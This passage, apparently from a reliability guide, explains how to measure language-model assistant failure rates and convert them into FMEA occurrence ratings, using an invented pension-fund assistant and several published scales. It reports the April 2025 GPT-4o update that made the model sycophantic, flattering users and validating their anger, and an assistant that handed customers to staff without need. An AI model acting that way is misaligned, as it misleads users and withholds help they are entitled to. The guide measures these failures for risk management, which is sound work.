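Alcobaça and colleagues compared five versions of Nubank's card assistant, all of which used GPT-5.2. The assistant handed the customer to human staff unnecessarily in 16.0% to 34.0% of simulated conversations, depending on the version. Both versions with manually revised prompts did worse than the versions they were meant to improve, so a team can't assume that a careful edit will lower the rate.

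The bank also tried replacing GPT-5.2 with an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. In simulation, failures to complete the conversation fell from 37.6% to 22.6%, but failures in looking up the status of a request rose from 2.4% to 35.2%. Engineers then revised the prompt to reduce the lookup failures, and in a live trial the new model resolved more cases without human help. An average over the two kinds of failure would have hidden how much worse the lookups became, so an FMEA should carry over or replace the rate for each failure mode separately.

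Suppose a second pension fund adopts the invented assistant for its English-speaking members, who ask 40% document questions, 40% open questions and 20% calculations. With the original fund's rates for each task, the estimate is

0.40 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 4.6%

This corrects for the mix of requests but assumes that each task is as hard as before. If the second fund's documents are badly scanned and the failure rate for document questions is 4%, the overall rate is 5.8%. Finding this out requires grading a few hundred document answers at the second fund, because further sampling at the first fund would not reveal it.

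### The same system at a later date

A rate can change even when the operator changes nothing. Misbehavior rates in the GPT-5 series typically varied more from week to week than from model to model, but the largest changes came with new models. So while the model stays the same, the rate usually won't jump suddenly, but it can drift by as much as it would change with an ordinary upgrade. Williams and colleagues used prompts from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

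A provider can also change a model without renaming it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and that no pre-release test had tracked sycophancy. A sycophancy rate measured the week before the update would have been wrong the week after, and user ratings would have given little warning because people tended to like the new answers.

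Developers who use a model through an API face the same risk. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), reported that GPT-4 identified 97.6% of prime numbers in March 2023 and only 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't, so neither could really do the task. The change in behavior was real, but the test made it look like a collapse in ability. This mistake is easy to repeat with any test set in which all the correct answers are alike.

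If a vendor offers dated versions of a model, the operator can choose one and avoid unannounced updates until the vendor retires it. A model's name alone doesn't identify which version someone tested. OpenAI warns in its system cards that the figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch.

### A checklist for reusing a rate

The pension fund now has a forecast of 2.4% for its new model. Three-quarters of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were within a factor of two of the true rate. With an error of up to that size, the fund's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 4.8%. The analyst can enter a provisional rating based on this range, then replace it soon after launch by grading real responses. Grading 1,000 of them would give a margin of error of about one percentage point, not counting grader errors.

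The analyst can use this checklist to decide whether an existing rate still applies. Even one entry in the last column requires a new measurement.

| What to compare | Reuse the rate if | Measure again if |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Both rates count the same failure per response, claim or conversation | The definition changed and nobody has regraded the old responses |
| Grader | The version and instructions are the same, and a specialist has checked it on this model's answers | The grader or the model it grades has changed |
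| Model | The dated version and settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort, are identical | The vendor has updated or replaced the model, even under the same name |
| System prompt | The text is identical | Anyone has changed the instructions on what to answer, when to refuse or how to format replies |
| Documents and search | The search system is the same and the documents are of similar quality | The operator has changed the search system or added a new kind of document |
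| Tools and filters | The model can take the same actions and the same checks apply | The operator has added a tool, removed a filter or changed when the model must ask permission |
| Requests | Tasks and languages have the same shares, or the analyst has reweighted them | A new group of users arrives, or people bring a task that the old sample didn't cover |
| Date | Recent samples stay within the control limits | A sample crosses the limits, or nobody has taken one since the last known change |

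## Converting the rate into an occurrence rating

The pension fund's worksheet has a column for an occurrence rating from 1 to 10, and the analyst has a rate of 3.2%. A lookup table converts the rate to a rating, and FMEA teams have used measured rates this way before. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* calculated the percentage of failures in 16,855 weekly tests of radiotherapy equipment and looked up the matching occurrence value. However, the same rate can get different ratings from different published tables.

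### The 2008 AIAG table

AIAG's 2008 manual attaches a reference rate to each class. Accendo Reliability advises a team to use the higher number when its estimate falls between two classes, which produces the bands in the last column:

| Class | Reference rate | Rates that get this class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | above 5% |
| 9 | 1 in 20 | above 2%, up to 5% |
| 8 | 1 in 50 | above 1%, up to 2% |
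| 7 | 1 in 100 | above 0.2%, up to 1% |
| 6 | 1 in 500 | above 0.05%, up to 0.2% |
| 5 | 1 in 2,000 | above 0.01%, up to 0.05% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | above 0.001%, up to 0.01% |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | up to 0.001% |

Classes 2 and 1 are for even rarer failures. Two of these rows match Accendo Reliability's worked examples, in which a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 gets a 5 and a rate of 1 in 100,000 gets a 3. An analyst should check the other rows against the manual before using them, because an older AIAG table with different rates is still in circulation.

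The invented fund's rates get these ratings:

| Invented example | Rate | About 1 in | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information, per response | 3.2% | 31 | 9 |
| False information, per conversation | 12.2% | 8 | 10 |
| False information, per claim | 0.7% | 144 | 7 |
| Verified complaints, per response | 0.04% | 2,500 | 5 |
| Document questions, in English | 1% | 100 | 7 |
| Open questions, in English | 8% | 13 | 10 |
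| Calculations, in English | 5% | 20 | 9 |
| Harmful output, weighted by exposure | 0.0012% | 83,000 | 4 |
| Harmful output, raw red-team success rate | 6% | 17 | 10 |

The fund's row has a rating of 9 because the fund counts failures per response. An analyst who counted complaints instead would enter 5 for the same assistant, and one who copied the red-team figure would rate harmful output six classes too high. At the edge of a band, a small difference can change the rating. If the rate for document questions were 1.1% instead of 1%, their rating would be 8.

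Misstated entitlements are the fund's most serious false answers, and it gives them their own row. If 5% of false answers misstate what a member is entitled to, the rate is 0.05 × 3.2%, or 0.16% of responses. That is 1 in 625, which corresponds to an occurrence rating of 6.

Splitting a row can make a common failure look rarer. If the fund divided its false answers equally among ten causes, each cause would have a rate of 0.32% and a rating of 7, and the worksheet would contain no 9. The fund should therefore keep the total rate next to any rows it splits off.

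### One rate on several scales

Johnson's *FMECA* reproduces the older AIAG table, which runs from 1 in 2 for a rating of 10 down to 1 in 1,500,000 for a rating of 1. The 2022 paper *Managing uncertainty of expert's assessment in FMEA with the belief divergence measure* still uses those rates. The software described in iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* also uses them to calculate a rating from the number of errors in a sample. It rates one error in 20 as a 7, while the 2008 table rates it as a 9.

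Anderson lists two textbook scales, by Dieter (2000) and McDermott (1996). McDermott's has one column for occurrences per number of events and another for occurrences over time, such as "per week". The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) uses lettered levels, with example probabilities in an optional appendix:

| Level | Probability of occurrence |
|---|---|
| A, Frequent | 1 in 10 or more |
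| B, Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C, Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| D, Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| E, Improbable | below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| F, Eliminated | the hazard no longer exists |

Rounding up between classes as before, three of the fund's rows get the following ratings:

| Scale | False information (1 in 31) | Misstated entitlement (1 in 625) | Harmful output (1 in 83,000) |
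|---|---|---|---|
| AIAG, 2008 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| AIAG, older table | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Dieter | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| McDermott, by events | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| McDermott, by time | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| MIL-STD-882E | B | C | D |

Five of the six scales rank the three failures in the same order. On McDermott's time scale, false information and misstated entitlements both get a 10, because each happens more than once a day.

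McDermott's two columns give different ratings because they match only at a particular volume of work. A rating of 7 means one failure in 100 events or one a month, which are equivalent only for a process that runs about 100 times a month. The figures for 6 and 8 imply a similar volume. The fund's assistant gives 600,000 responses a month, so even a failure that affects 1 response in 83,000 happens every few days.

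The military levels are coarse for rare events. At the fund's 7.3 million responses a year, the Remote level covers anything from about 7 to 7,300 harmful outputs a year.

The military standard also requires a stated exposure for any numerical probability. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on using the standard, gives the example of a part that fails on average once in 100,000 hours. Over 2,000 hours of use, its chance of failing is

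1 − e^(−2,000 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 2%

which is Probable. Over 200 hours, the chance would be 0.2%, which is Occasional, although the part is no different. The fund's assistant likewise has a Probable failure per response but a Frequent one per member per year, since a member who receives ten responses has about a 28% chance of getting a false one.

### Ratings based on controls

In 2019, AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that makes little use of failure rates. Quality Digest (2020) explains that the handbook bases the occurrence rating on the controls that prevent the failure. A team can give a 1 only if the cause physically can't produce the failure, for example because a part's shape makes it impossible to fit backwards. If the controls depend on people following instructions, the best possible rating is a 2.

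Quality Digest applies the criteria to a drilling job in which workers had to position a metal part by eye. Worker vigilance is only "somewhat effective" as a control, so the occurrence rating is about 8. Mechanical plungers that push the part into position could lower the rating to 2 or 3.

The instruction in the fund's system prompt to answer from the supplied documents resembles an instruction to a worker, because the model can fail to follow it. A program that copies a contribution limit directly from the fund's database into the answer is more like the plungers. Under the handbook's criteria, the fund would therefore get a better rating if it replaced instructions with software that makes an error impossible, which would be a sensible change. But an analyst can't predict from the wording of an instruction how well a model will follow it, as the tests of approval policies showed, so a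 rating based on controls alone would be largely a guess.

The handbook leaves some room for measurement. A team can lower an occurrence rating based on product validation, according to a note in an errata sheet from AIAG & VDA (2020). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another car-industry standard, includes content from the handbook and has revised occurrence criteria.

Carl Carlson of Accendo Reliability supports the move away from rates. He says the rates in published scales are only a guideline and the team's judgment should decide. But *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (2008) reports that when car-industry teams had no field data and relied on verbal criteria or "feel", their ratings often varied widely between projects and even within the same project. The fund has field data, so it has less reason to accept that variation.

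### Why the top classes fill up

Seven of the ten classes in the 2008 table cover rates of 1% or less. That makes sense for parts, because a car with 1,000 parts that each failed 1% of the time would average ten failures. Language models make factual errors much more often, and most published rates fall in the top two classes.

Converting a rate into a rating can hide large differences. In OpenAI's figures for major errors in ordinary ChatGPT use, GPT-4o's rate of 20.6% and GPT-5-main's 11.6% both get a 10, although GPT-5-main made errors in little more than half as many responses. GPT-5-thinking's 4.8% gets a 9. On HalluHard's difficult questions, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%, but both rates get a 10, so a team that tracked only the rating would conclude that search made no difference.

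Time-based scales can be worse for a busy service. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* adapted the occurrence scale to nursing work and gave a 10 to anything that happens more than once in an eight-hour shift. On that scale, any failure of the pension assistant more common than about 1 in 6,700 responses would get a 10.

### Building a scale that fits the use

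The intensive-care team was right to adapt the scale to its own work, and the fund can do the same. The fund's scale needs a stated unit, boundaries that separate the rates the fund expects, and enough low classes for rare but serious failures. The fund should set the boundaries before it sees the results, so that it can't move one to lower an unwelcome rating from 9 to 8.

The invented fund could use this scale, in which a rate exactly on a boundary gets the higher class:

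| Class | Share of responses that fail | The fund's rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% or more | – |
| 9 | 6% to 20% | Open questions |
| 8 | 2% to 6% | All false information; calculations |
| 7 | 0.6% to 2% | Document questions |
| 6 | 0.2% to 0.6% | – |
| 5 | 0.06% to 0.2% | Misstated entitlements |
| 4 | 0.006% to 0.06% | – |
| 3 | 0.0006% to 0.006% | Harmful output |
| 2 | below 0.0006% | – |
| 1 | The system can't produce the failure | – |

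The boundaries between the highest ratings are about a factor of three apart, so a large improvement in a common failure usually changes the rating. GPT-4o would get a 10, GPT-5-main a 9 and GPT-5-thinking an 8. The rating still improves only modestly, because the ten classes cover rates from 1 response in 5 to fewer than 1 in 100,000.

Changing the scale also affects how the team can use the ratings. The 2019 handbook replaces the risk priority number with an action priority, a table that assigns high, medium or low priority to each of the 1,000 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, point out that a team should review this table before using it with a different scale. For example, "more than once per day" has an occurrence rating of 7 in the handbook but 9 or 10 in joint German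 recommendations for radiotherapy. A hospital that used its own 9 in the handbook's table could give a failure a higher priority than the handbook's 7 would.

Instead of reviewing all 1,000 combinations, Kornek and Bert calculate a weighted sum:

score = w_S × severity + w_O × occurrence + w_D × detection

The weights add up to 3, with severity weighted at least as heavily as occurrence, and occurrence at least as heavily as detection. Thresholds on the score then set the priority, and a department can adjust them to suit its own scale. The pension fund could use the same method. Its new ratings would still not be comparable with those of a supplier that uses the AIAG table, so each rating needs a label naming its scale.

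### Rating an uncertain rate

The fund's 3.2% happens to be near the middle of class 9, which covers rates from 2% to 5%. That gives the estimate some room for error. If the true rate could be higher or lower by a given factor, the 2008 table gives these classes:

| Error factor | Possible rate | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1% to 4.8% | 9 |
| 2 | 1.6% to 6.4% | 8 to 10 |
| 5 | 0.64% to 16% | 7 to 10 |

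Errors of this size are realistic, since most of OpenAI's forecasts for new models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The fund's estimate for its current assistant is more precise. The narrowest of the earlier intervals runs from 2.1% to 4.3%, and the rating is 9 at both ends. The replacement model's forecast of 2.4% gets a provisional rating of 9, but its range of 1.2% to 4.8% covers ratings 8 and 9.

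Software that converts counts to ratings automatically can hide a lot of uncertainty. In iGrafx's example, one error in a sample of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 25% for the error rate. On the older AIAG table that iGrafx uses, that interval spans ratings 5 to 9, but the worksheet would show only a 7.

When the interval spans more than one class, the analyst can enter the class of the point estimate, the class of the upper bound or a range. Point estimates treat every row alike, so they are best for ranking. But they don't show whether a 4 is based on years of logs or a rough calculation.

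Engineers use upper bounds to avoid underestimating dangerous failures. In one of Smith's examples, a component has no failures in 577 trials, and the analyst uses 0.52%, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. But a small sample can make a failure look common. If the fund tested 30 prompts and saw no harmful output, the upper bound would be about 10% and the rating would be 10. With 3,000 clean responses, the bound would be 1 in 1,000 and the rating would be 6. If a team used upper bounds for every row, the least-tested failures would rise to the top of the worksheet, whether or not they were common.

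A range shows the uncertainty best, but most worksheets and priority tables accept only one number. The fund can record the point estimate's class, note the range beside it, and look up the priority at both ends. If both ends give the same priority, more grading wouldn't change the decision. If they differ, the fund should use the class at the upper end of the range for failures with a severity of 9 or 10 until it has better data.

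If the analyst found only one misstated entitlement among the 19 false answers the specialist identified, such errors could make up anywhere from about 0.1% to 26% of all false answers. The rating of 6 could then be anything from 4 to 7, even if the overall rate of 3.2% were exact. Because the most serious row has the weakest estimate, the specialist's time is better spent reading more false answers than narrowing the overall rate.

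### When the count matters more than the class

A rating based on responses doesn't show how many failures occur. A small fund with the same assistant and 200 responses a day would also get a 9, with about six false answers a day instead of 640. If correcting each one takes ten minutes, the small fund needs about an hour of staff time a day and the large one needs 107 hours. The large fund's rating would stay the same even if its traffic doubled and it had 1,280 false answers a day.

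Even a middling rating can hide a serious problem. The 6 for misstated entitlements corresponds to 32 a day, or nearly 12,000 a year.

The Department of Defense partly addresses this by describing each probability level separately for a single item and for a whole fleet, and by asking users to state the fleet's size. Smith applies the fleet wording to rollovers of armoured vehicles. A fleet of 20,000 vehicles had 751 rollovers in almost five years, 21 of them fatal. He rates the hazard as Occasional, which for a fleet means that it "will occur several times". Per vehicle, the rate is about 3.8% for all rollovers, which would be Probable on the numerical scale, and 0.1% for fatal ones, which would be Occasional. The level therefore depends on which event the team is rating and whether it uses the verbal description or the numerical scale.

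The fund should write the daily count beside the rating. The rating helps the team compare failure modes, and the count helps it decide how many people it needs to handle them.

### Whether to keep the ratings

If the analyst already has a rate and a count, converting them to an occurrence rating loses information. Rates of 2.1% and 4.9% get the same rating although one is more than twice the other, while 4.9% and 5.1% get different ratings.

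Multiplying the ratings to get a risk priority number makes the loss worse. The fund's false information has an occurrence rating of 9 and its harmful output has a 4, so the false information counts as 2.25 times as frequent, although its rate is about 2,700 times as high. In an example from Quality Digest, a failure that can kill a customer and one that causes a minor annoyance both have a risk priority number of 240.

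Pan and colleagues use a measure of risk that works directly with rates:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

If a misstated entitlement costs €500 on average and any other false answer costs €5, the 32 misstated entitlements cost €16,000 a day and the other 608 false answers cost about €3,000. The failures in the row with the lower occurrence rating therefore do about five times as much damage. However, Pan and colleagues warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an average severity can depend heavily on cases that nobody has seen yet.

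The argument for classes is that a worksheet has to cover failures with no usable count as well as those with one. The fund can't calculate a rate for an attack that nobody has tried, but its team can still agree on a rough class and compare it with the other rows. Requiring numerical analyses could also lead to wrong conclusions and a false sense of certainty, according to a study for the Pentagon that Smith describes. He recommends numbers for severe hazards and for requirements with a numerical limit, and words for simpler programmes or those with little failure data.

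Both arguments have merit, and the fund can accommodate both by recording the rate as the main result and deriving the class from it. Anyone who uses a different scale can then convert the rate again, which they couldn't do with only a 9 because the 3.2% can't be recovered from it.

### Occurrence in AI-FMEA proposals

Published proposals for applying FMEA to AI give little help with this step. Pan and colleagues' paper, from September 2026, summarizes 12 AI failure modes in a table, including hallucination, unsafe actions and memory poisoning. The table has columns for the level at which each failure arises, its typical causes, detection signals and engineering controls, but none for occurrence.

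That omission is reasonable in a general table, since how often a model hallucinates depends on the deployment. Pan and colleagues also decline to calculate rates from incident reports that don't state the exposure, and use those reports only to classify causes. They call for registries that publish the number of systems in use, task-hours or tool calls. A fund that adopted their table would have to add its own occurrence column to rank the rows by frequency.

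Touzet and colleagues say that many organisations use rating scales for AI risks partly because the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped. They prefer numerical estimates with explicit uncertainty where possible. They warn that a model's capability score is an input to a risk estimate and can't replace one.

The term "AI-FMEA" can also refer to using a language model to write an FMEA, which can mislead readers searching the literature. *Intelligent Operational Risk Management Using the Enhanced FMEA Method and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term this way for a welding process, and its occurrence ratings concern welding defects, not the model's own errors.

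### A completed record

The fund's record for "gives false information" contains everything another analyst would need to check the rating or convert it to another scale. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The response contains at least one false statement, whether or not a supplied document supports it |
| Unit | One response; unanswered questions stay in the denominator |
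| Profile | 70% document questions, 20% open questions, 10% calculations; 85% English, 15% Spanish |
| Configuration | The dated model version, system prompt, document collection, search settings, temperature and filter in use during the sample month |
| Sample | 3,000 responses drawn at random from the month's 600,000, excluding staff tests |
| Grader | A language model, checked against a specialist's labels on 600 random responses; sensitivity 0.84, specificity 0.98 |
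| Rate | 3.2% |
| 95% interval | 2.1% to 4.3%, including uncertainty about the grader |
| Volume | About 640 false responses a day |
| Occurrence rating | 9 on the 2008 AIAG table, and 9 at both ends of the interval |
| Related rows | Misstated entitlements: 0.16%, rating 6, possible range 4 to 7 |
| Expiry | When the vendor retires the model in eight weeks, or sooner if the configuration changes or a weekly sample of 1,000 falls outside 1.5% to 4.9% |
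| Replacement model | Provisional 9, from a forecast of 2.4% with a range of 1.2% to 4.8%; grade 1,000 real responses soon after launch |
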